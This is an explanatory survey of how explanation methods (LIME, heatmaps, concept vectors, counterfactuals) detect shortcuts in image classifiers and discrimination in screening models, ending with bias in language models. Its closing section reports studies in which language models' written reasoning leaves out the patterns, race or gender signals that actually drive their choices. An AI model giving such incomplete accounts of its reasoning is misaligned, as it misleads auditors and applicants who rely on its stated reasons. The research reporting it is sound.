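An engineer can check an explanation of the fever-and-tag formula against the formula itself, but she has no known formula to check against when a classifier is trained on real photographs or X-rays. For years, the main evidence that explanations would help her with such classifiers came from a few striking examples. In the best-known cases, the investigators knew more or could test more than someone who has just received a finished model.

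### Wolves, horses and COVID-19

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

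That is a large change, but the same students answered twice, and no control group answered a second time without explanations. Nearly half had also guessed the answer before seeing the explanations. More importantly, none of the students saw a reliable classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would have made them suspicious of a reliable one too.

The second case is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels,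 to produce heatmaps. For some photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a source tag was printed. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, a pattern nobody had noticed before.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This is a better example of discovery than the wolf example because the flaw was real and unexpected. Still, the investigators had the advantage of a second model whose heatmaps looked different, and they were looking at photographs that contained the tag.

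The neural network also relied on a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, but found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for a whole class and sorts them into clusters, so that a person has to look at only a few typical patterns. One cluster for aeroplanes highlighted the image borders. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the margins, and on aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. However, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious correlation.

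In the third case, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, examined classifiers trained in the same way as several published ones. The investigators had two good reasons to suspect shortcuts before they computed any heatmap. First, all the COVID-19 cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and all the other X-rays came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the label. Second, the classifiers lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals.

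The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the diaphragm. To test the effect of the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative X-ray by about a million, and only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches raised the odds more. In an X-ray without COVID-19, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These increases come from individual images and may not be typical, but editing an image directly tests whether a feature changes the classifier's output, which a heatmap can't do.

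### A signal the engineer already suspects

Alongside these successes, other researchers repeatedly found that people struggled to spot a model's flaws with the same kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict, suspecting that the result depends on whether the person already knows what to look for.

Researchers added one of three signals to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were 12,282 X-rays of hands in five age groups, 5,778 X-rays of knees with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The spurious score was above 0.85 for models that relied on the added signal and below 0.1 for normal models, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation of each model should show.

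Adebayo and colleagues tested four heatmap techniques: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image (50 in this study). Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network. They compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high.

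The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. The "ideal heatmap" highlights the planted signal and nothing else.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: spurious model on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
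| False alarm: normal against spurious model, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown tag: normal against spurious model, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Known blur: spurious model on blurred images, against the ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag, and looks at tagged X-rays, has a good chance of seeing the tag highlighted. The spurious model scores between 0.65 and 0.81 on this test, but the normal model, which ignores the tag, still scores between 0.46 and 0.61. Its heatmaps highlight the tag somewhat less, and an engineer with only one model couldn't tell how much highlighting indicates that the model relies on the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

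Guided backpropagation has the best score for the known tag and the worst scores for false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which techniques of this kind barely depended on what the later layers of a network had learned. If so, guided backpropagation may highlight a tag mainly because it is sharp and conspicuous.

No heatmap technique worked well on the blurred background. Scores for the known blur were between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hands, and no higher than 0.35 on the knees or dogs. A blur has no outline, and an engineer who saw a heatmap spread over the background might not recognize the blur as a signal. One appendix table lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on the hands. This is hard to reconcile with the low scores, but the main text and the more detailed results both report a failure.

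TCAV, a concept activation method, produced fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues gave it sets of images for the tag, the stripes and the blur, along with medical concepts that a radiologist had marked, such as the wrist and the finger joints. For the tag and the stripes, TCAV distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones and didn't indicate that the normal models relied on either. It failed on the blur, even though they tested for it specifically.

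Influence functions also worked when the signal was known. For a tagged X-ray, the spurious model's most influential training examples included more tagged X-rays. But the engineer has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice the tags in the ranking. A common measure of quality checks only whether the top-ranked examples belong to the right class. By that measure, the spurious model looks better than the normal one, because every tagged training image belonged to the same class.

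### A signal that nobody has named

The "unknown tag" row of the table applies to an engineer who doesn't suspect a problem and has only clean X-rays. A high score in that row means that the two models' heatmaps look alike, so she would see no sign of the problem in them.

Three of the four techniques scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the rule of thumb, so the spurious model's heatmaps looked different. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless concluded that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal. The conclusion is probably right, but the score is poor evidence for it.

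The score compares two models, but the engineer has only one. If she also had a normal model for the same task, she could see that the heatmaps differ, but not which model is at fault or whether the tag caused the difference. Two sound networks that start training from different random values may also produce different heatmaps, so a score of 0.37 means little until someone has measured how much the heatmaps of such networks usually differ. And if she already knew that one model was sound, she could use that one.

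Comparisons are more useful to someone choosing between two models. In an experiment with text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME explanations from two models side by side. One model, which had learned from meaningless features such as email headers, scored 94.0% on the standard test, against 88.6% for a cleaned-up version. On websites from outside the dataset, it scored 57.3% against 69.0%. Most people picked the better model from the explanations, despite its lower score on the standard test. They could tell that a header was irrelevant by reading it, but they couldn't judge a faint difference between two heatmaps of a hand in the same way.

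Concept activation didn't detect the spurious models when the tag wasn't among the tested concepts. The scores for the wrist, the finger joints and the other medical concepts were statistically indistinguishable between the spurious and the normal models. A technique called ACE is designed to remove the need to name concepts by cutting images into segments and testing those. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the cutting step on the planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

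### What 200 people concluded

In the blinded study, a rating of 1 meant that a participant would "definitely not" recommend the dog breed classifier, and 5 meant "definitely". The hint in the table is the warning about possible spurious signals that one group received. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Spurious model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, hint |
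|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the hint, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a 4. Each of the three explanations lowered this to 3, the midpoint of the scale, a statistically significant change. People who saw explanations doubted the model but didn't reject it, and those who saw influence functions had the same doubts about the normal model.

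People rejected the spurious model only when they were given concept activation with the hint, where its median rating was 2. The normal model's median fell to 3 in the same condition, so the gap between the models was one point, the same as without the hint. The hint seems to have made these participants stricter in general. However, a median on a five-point scale is a crude measure and can hide a lot of disagreement.

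Only 51 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Specialists who audit models might do better, but there is little room for improvement with heatmaps, since even someone who read them perfectly would see the tag highlighted for a normal model.

### Information that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, responds directly to this work. It tests whether explanations contain any information about a spurious correlation, even if people can't see it, by having a machine examine the explanations instead of an engineer.

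Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each of three planted signals: a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The images were simple computer-generated shapes. They computed explanations for 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether its model was spurious. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

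| Explanation | Correct, flat shapes | Correct, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these results are better than guessing. The classifier judged the model correctly from its heatmaps of 3D shapes at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to a class that the signal had never affected. A person sees nothing unusual in those heatmaps. The classifier had to judge models it had never seen, so chance differences between networks can't explain its success, as they could in the comparison between two individual models.

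But this doesn't give the engineer a usable detector. The classifier that recognised reliance on a stripe was trained on 70 models that relied on the same stripe. To build such a classifier, she would already have to know the signal, and then she could test for it directly. Cardozo and colleagues say the next task is to find ways to extract the hidden information.

They also criticise the similarity scores. They constructed artificial heatmaps, some perfect and some pure noise. The perfect ones scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965, so the measure isn't much use for telling them apart. The problem may be less severe on X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues report that two images of random noise score almost 0 in their setting. But the criticism suggests treating the second decimal place in their results with caution.

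### Concept vectors that follow the background

Concept activation was the only technique that led anyone to reject the spurious model, so it matters whether a concept vector represents its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with 148 everyday concepts, such as "car", "dog" and "building", in a widely used image network.

For each concept, they first trained an ordinary linear classifier on the network's activations, using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. They then ran it on more images without the concept and collected 50 false positives, such as pictures without a car that it labelled "car". Finally, they trained a second classifier with those 50 images as its positive examples, so the training data for the second "car" classifier contained no cars.

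On new images, the ordinary classifiers detected their concepts with 81% average accuracy, and those trained without examples of the concept reached 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

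An ordinary concept vector therefore responds in large part to the concept's usual surroundings. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation. The one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The standard safeguard for TCAV is to repeat the test with different random images and reject vectors that give inconsistent results. This wouldn't catch the problem, because a vector that always responds to roads gives consistent results.

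Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues still see some value in the vectors. Moving the activations in the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. The vectors improved when training used outlines of the object or ignored the position of features.

The finding is a bigger problem for some uses of concept activation than others. An engineer testing for a hospital tag can avoid the problem by pasting the tag onto half of a set of similar X-rays, but she can't do the same with "cloudy lung" or "old patient". If most of her example images of cloudy lungs carry the tag, the tag could cause a high score for "cloudy lung", and she might trust a model that relies on a spurious correlation.

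### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Several newer techniques try to list possible spurious correlations without any hint from a person. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) developed one for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them in layers. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's computation using features of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or windows, and the transcoder's weights show how strongly a feature in one layer affects features in later layers. The result is a map of connected concepts, which they call a concept circuit.

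One method for finding spurious correlations measures how strongly each concept influences the features the model uses to predict a class, and how often the concept is active in images of that class. It treats a concept with a strong influence as genuine evidence if the concept is often active in those images, and as a suspected spurious correlation if it is rarely active.

In a transformer trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the rule picked out graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by other means. This agreement is encouraging, but two examples don't show how many shortcuts the rule misses or how many legitimate concepts it wrongly flags. The evidence that the circuits reflect what the models use is stronger. When Chen, Li and Peng disabled the ten most heavily weighted concepts for a class, the average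 accuracy of CLIP, an image model, fell from 60% to 22%. Disabling random concepts didn't lower it.

The rule would have trouble identifying a hospital tag as spurious. In the hand X-rays used by Adebayo and colleagues, every training image from the pre-puberty group had the tag. A tag that strongly influences the model and appears in every image of the class looks like genuine evidence. The engineer would need X-rays of the same age group without the tag, presumably from another hospital. Chen, Li and Peng took their images from three different collections to reduce this kind of problem.

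They also used concept circuits to repair a bird classifier that relied on the background. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds photographed on land, but fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds photographed on land. They already knew that the background was the problem and used training images sorted by background, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can discover a spurious correlation. A person still has to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what it represents.

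*DEXTER* (2025) combines generated images with written explanations to show what a classifier responds to. In its results for the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. Like the graffiti, this is easy to judge because everyone knows what a dog sled is. If the classifier responded to the edge of an X-ray or a slight difference in contrast, the engineer might need a radiologist to tell her whether that feature matters.

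### Other hospitals and altered images

The simplest alternative to all of these techniques is to test the model on data from other hospitals. Testers don't need to suspect a spurious correlation beforehand or explain the model's predictions. The test also measures how often the model is wrong on new patients, which is what matters to a hospital. In the COVID-19 study, it gave the first clear sign of a problem.

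DeGrave and colleagues warn that a classifier can pass such a test and still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can do well in both by detecting sex. The patient's position also remained a usable shortcut across their two datasets. The researchers estimate that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease, even though the classifiers kept half of their performance at new hospitals.

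Researchers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* describes networks, called detectives, that each try to separate positive from negative cases using one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective does better than chance, the shortcut exists in the dataset. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had put together. This method tests only for shortcuts that somebody has built a detective for, so it also depends on a list of suspected shortcuts.

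Generated images can suggest spurious features that nobody has thought to test. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. An engineer can see each change by comparing the two versions, whereas a heatmap would only show where to look. The network had learned how the two sets of X-rays differed, not which of those differences the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the altered images through their classifiers, and the predictions reliably changed. This shows that the altered features together affected the predictions, but not which ones did. To test the markers separately, they had to swap them by hand.

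*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects more generally that a change in a generated image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or a flaw in the search. Its method uses no generator and builds the altered image from the parts of the input that affect the classifier. The result may look less realistic, but that is an acceptable trade-off for someone auditing a model.

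Altered images can also help repair a classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) presents counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that generates images that change the classifier's answer, collects a teacher's feedback on them, and adds them to the training data. On five datasets it outperformed the alternatives without anyone naming the spurious signal beforehand. The teacher still has to recognise irrelevant changes, such as a new tag on an X-ray of the same patient in the same condition, but this is easier than thinking of them in advance.

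Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, and found it the most consistently effective. Bender had helped to develop it, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be welcome. Every method in the study was also hard to tune. Choosing the settings for a repair requires images that break the spurious correlation, such as healthy patients with the tag and sick ones without it. The validation sets contained too few of these for Delzer and Bender to choose reliably between corrected models.

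## Finding discrimination between groups of people

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag onto an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes. Discrimination is harder to test for, because a model can disadvantage a group without using any data on who belongs to it.

Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model that receives each person's postcode and group membership. In group A, 80 of the 100 applicants live in postcode 1, compared with 30 of the 100 in group B. Everyone else lives in postcode 2. The model's only rule is to approve applicants who live in postcode 1. This is about as interpretable as a model can be, and it doesn't use group membership, but it approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

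Group membership is a protected attribute here, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not determine the decision. Postcode is a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about the protected attribute.

| Method | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution (Shapley values, averaged over comparisons with all applicants) | Group: 0 for everyone. Postcode: +0.45 for each approved applicant, −0.55 for each rejected one |
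| Counterfactual explanation | Changing the group reverses no decisions. Changing the postcode reverses all 200 |
| Comparison of group outcomes | Approval rates of 80% and 30%, a ratio of 0.375 |

The zeros are correct because the formula doesn't use the group. The inequality comes from where the applicants live. If the company deleted the group column, the zeros would disappear from the explanation, but the same people would get interviews.

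The conditional version of Shapley values, which divides credit among correlated features, gives group membership a score of +0.125 for everyone in group A and −0.125 for everyone in group B. These scores would alert the engineer, but the difference between them, 0.25, is only half the real gap in approval rates.

The counterfactual test can miss the effects of past discrimination, even though it seems a natural definition of equal treatment. It checks whether a woman from group B would have got an interview if she had belonged to group A and everything else about her had stayed the same. No rejected applicant would have, so the test finds no discrimination. But if landlords in postcode 1 used to turn people from group B away, her address is itself a result of discrimination, and holding it fixed leaves that out of the comparison.

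Only comparing outcomes reveals the gap. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio doesn't establish whether the gap is justified, and other measures may give different results. If 60 people in each group could do the job well, the model rejects at least half of the good candidates in group B and at most a third of those in group A. If instead the good candidates were exactly the people in postcode 1, the model would make no errors, but the ratio would still be 0.375.

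### When people judge a model's fairness

A model that uses a protected attribute directly should be easier to catch. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a simple model on records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend, with race as one of the inputs. They trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight of race in the formula from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of 160 online participants saw predictions from one version with one of four kinds of explanation:

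- the weight of each feature, as a row of plus or minus signs
- the share of training cases in each category, such as an age band, that had the predicted outcome
- the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction, which is a counterfactual explanation
- the outcomes of identical or similar past cases

Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the software had made its predictions about six defendants fairly. For two of the defendants, a change of race alone would have reversed the prediction. On average, participants rated the original model as less fair than the processed one. They also rated the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the other four, and the counterfactual explanation widened this gap more than the feature weights did (p = 0.02). This makes sense because the counterfactual explanation showed participants explicitly that a defendant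 of another race would have received a different prediction.

The effect depended on whether participants objected to the use of race. About a third considered it fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. People can learn from an explanation that a model uses race, but they may disagree about whether that is a flaw. The evidence that counterfactuals are particularly good at exposing the original model's flaw is also weaker than it looks, because the result was not significant (p = 0.66) until Dodge and colleagues added participants' prior opinions to the analysis (p = 0.03).

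Changing a defendant's race reversed only 23 of about 1,000 test predictions, all of them close calls. The researchers made such cases a third of those each participant saw, but someone who read explanations for randomly chosen defendants would see one in about every 44 cases. Changing the race in every record by computer and counting the reversals would be quicker than reading explanations.

### Lower ratings and fairer decisions

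The defendants experiment measured opinions about a model. It did not measure whether explanations lead people to treat groups more equally, and the results for the two can differ.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide, with advice from an AI, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation of the advice. Another saw LIME highlights of job-related words, such as "research", and a third saw highlights of words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same advice. That advice was right for eight biographies. In the other six, the errors followed gender stereotypes, as the AI labelled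 three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Since the advice was identical, the one-point difference in fairness ratings can't reflect any difference in outcomes. People were judging the vocabulary.

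The gendered highlights halved the gap in errors but didn't improve accuracy (p = 0.26 across the three conditions), so people had not become better at spotting bad advice. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people shown job-related words, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study. Participants classified more women as professors, correctly or not, and mistook more male professors for teachers. Part of the narrower gap therefore came from new errors about men. This is fairer by a measure that compares error rates, but a company that wanted to overlook fewer good candidates would have gained little.

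The job-related highlights are more worrying because they made the AI look fairer while participants' errors became more stereotyped. A developer might get the same combination by removing every gendered word from a model's vocabulary, which looks like a sensible precaution. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work on the same kind of biographies, in which models disadvantaged women in male-dominated occupations even without explicit gender words. Developers can also deliberately make explanations of a biased model look harmless, so an auditor should not accept a developer's reassuring explanation as proof of equal treatment.

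### Protected attributes and proxies compared

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people notice discrimination through a proxy. They took real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, linked to repayment so that a model would learn to favour men. Some participants saw the borrower's gender. Others saw a university instead, and several of the universities were women's colleges.

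The 350 participants each judged 20 borrowers in two rounds of ten. In each round, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the AI had failed the 0.8 test. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which universities were associated with women.

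The table shows how participants' ratings and decisions changed. The rating is how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the AI was fair to both genders. The ratio is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men in the participants' own decisions.

| Comparison | Fairness rating | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gender shown: explanation against none | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| University shown: explanation against none | +0.11 (may be chance) | −0.10 |
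| University shown, with explanation: after both disclosures against before | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| University shown, no explanation: after both disclosures against before | −0.42 | +0.06 (may be chance) |
| University shown: explanation and both disclosures against neither | −0.46 | +0.03 (may be chance) |

Explanations helped people notice that the AI was unfair when the screen showed borrowers' gender, but not when it showed their universities instead. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women, by 13 percentage points when gender was shown and 7 when it wasn't. Some appear to have accepted the model's bias against women's colleges, including one who wrote of a borrower, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

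Telling people about the bias and the link to universities helped those who had explanations. However, everyone received some disclosure between the rounds, so there was no group to show how much practice alone would have changed decisions. As the last row of the table shows, people with the explanation and both disclosures made decisions about as equal as people with no explanation or disclosure. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

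Explanations also raised measured accuracy, by about 4 points with gender and 2 with universities. However, Goyal and colleagues had to estimate the correct answers from data in which they had made women more likely to repay late, so a participant who copied the AI's bias scored as more accurate. A real lender could have the same problem if its past decisions or records were skewed.

Explanations that openly showed gender narrowed the gap in the biography experiment but widened it in the loan experiment. One possible reason is that the biography highlights were all gendered words, which gave people an obvious reason to reject the advice. In the loan task, gender was one bar among several, and the others may have made the prediction look well founded. The studies also measured fairness differently, one by error rates and the other by approval rates. Neither study tested these possible reasons,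 and both recruited members of the public, not professional recruiters or loan officers.

Explanations may keep affecting people's decisions after they are no longer shown. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding in rental housing, where explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers removed the AI's predictions and explanations.

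### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation technique may also work better for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often the simple formula that LIME fits around a case gives the same answer as the model it approximates. This agreement is called fidelity, and it is one limited measure of faithfulness. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the overall average.

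| Prediction | Groups compared | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 21-point shortfall is alarming, but most of the other shortfalls are small. LIME approximates logistic regression well for every group, probably because logistic regression is essentially a weighted sum, like the formula LIME fits. The worst-served group was not always a minority.

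SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because Shapley values always add up to the model's output. But a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are equally informative for every group. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as developers often do to keep explanations readable, it had gaps too.

An imitation of a model can also hide discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

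gap in the imitation − gap in the model = average error in group A − average error in group B

Suppose an imitation of the company's screening model rejects 10 people in group A whom the model approves, and approves 10 in group B whom the model rejects. The imitation approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The model approves 80% and 30%, a gap of 50 points. The imitation's fidelity is 90% in both groups, so a check for equal fidelity would not reveal this difference. An auditor needs to know how many errors there are in each group and whether they are approvals or rejections.

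Proxies for the protected attribute seem to cause part of the fidelity gaps. In all four datasets, a classifier could predict the protected attribute from the other features considerably better than chance. When the researchers restricted the intensive care data to ten features with little connection to sex, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points or less for two techniques that imitate the whole model, although larger gaps remained on a measure based on how the imitation ranks patients. Retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps on three datasets but did not remove them. Whether such gaps harm anyone is uncertain. Balagopalan and colleagues found worse decisions for the disadvantaged sex, but only in a simulation of law school admissions that borrowed its assumptions about human behaviour from a different task.

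A gap between groups at one hospital may not appear at another. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied an AI that rates surgeons' stitching from videos of prostate operations and highlights the moments behind a low rating. Trained raters marked the moments they considered relevant, and the researchers scored how well the AI's highlights matched, with 1 as a perfect match. At the Californian hospital whose videos had trained the AI, the score for needle handling was about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. At a German hospital it was 0.63 for both, and at one in Texas the gap was reversed, with 0.58 for smaller prostates and 0.63 for larger ones. Among medical students practising on a physical model, the highlights matched less well for men than for women.

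Prostate size is not a protected attribute. The study also measured only plausibility (whether the AI's highlights matched the moments raters marked), not faithfulness (whether the highlights show what drives the AI's ratings). Kiyasseh and colleagues also trained the AI to predict which moments the raters would mark. For needle handling, this improved the match for the worse-served groups at all three hospitals, but the new highlights may still not show what drives the AI's ratings.

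### Measuring the gap before explaining it

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, concentrates on outcomes. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and then an impact ratio:

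impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that output a score, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The company's screening model would have an impact ratio of 0.375 for group B, whether or not its formula included group membership. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to explain a low one. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

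Once an audit has found a gap, feature attributions can help trace it. If every applicant's Shapley values use the same set of people for comparison, they add up to the model's output minus the same average, so the gap splits exactly into one part per feature:

gap = Σᵢ (average φᵢ in group A − average φᵢ in group B)

In the example, postcode averages +0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, which accounts for the whole 50-point gap. In a model with more inputs, postcode might account for 35 points and years of experience for 15. The company would then have to justify each contribution separately, and experience would probably be easier to defend than postcode.

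Counterfactual explanations can show the same problem in individual cases. All 70 rejected applicants from group B would learn that a different address would have got them an interview, which gives them a specific rule to challenge. Neither technique predicts what will happen if the company removes postcode and retrains the model. The new model may use the applicant's school or commuting distance instead, so the auditor has to compare approval rates again.

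## Finding bias in language models

A language model that screens loan applicants reads each application as free text. Any name, hobby or turn of phrase could affect its decision, and the protected attribute may not be recorded as a separate field. An auditor can still compare approval rates between groups, but only if she has records of which applicants belong to each group.

Unlike X-ray classifiers, language models also write reasons for their decisions. The auditor can read those reasons, change one detail of an application to see whether the decision changes, or examine the model's internal computations.

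| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stated reasoning | The text the model writes | Factors that the model uses but doesn't write about |
| Changing one attribute | Permission to run the model many times | Attributes that nobody thinks of changing |
| Inspecting internal features | The model's activations | Features that the technique fails to extract, or that people misread |

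### Reasons that leave out race and gender

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

That pattern was artificial, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the same kind of omission in hiring. The researchers asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for signals of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a short, plain prompt, the interview rates of Black and white candidates were almost equal. The researchers then added a company's name, location and culture description, taken from Meta's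 public careers page. The gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting every phrase about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Those three commercial models had answered only "yes" or "no". When they wrote out their reasoning first, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decisions that an auditor wants explained.

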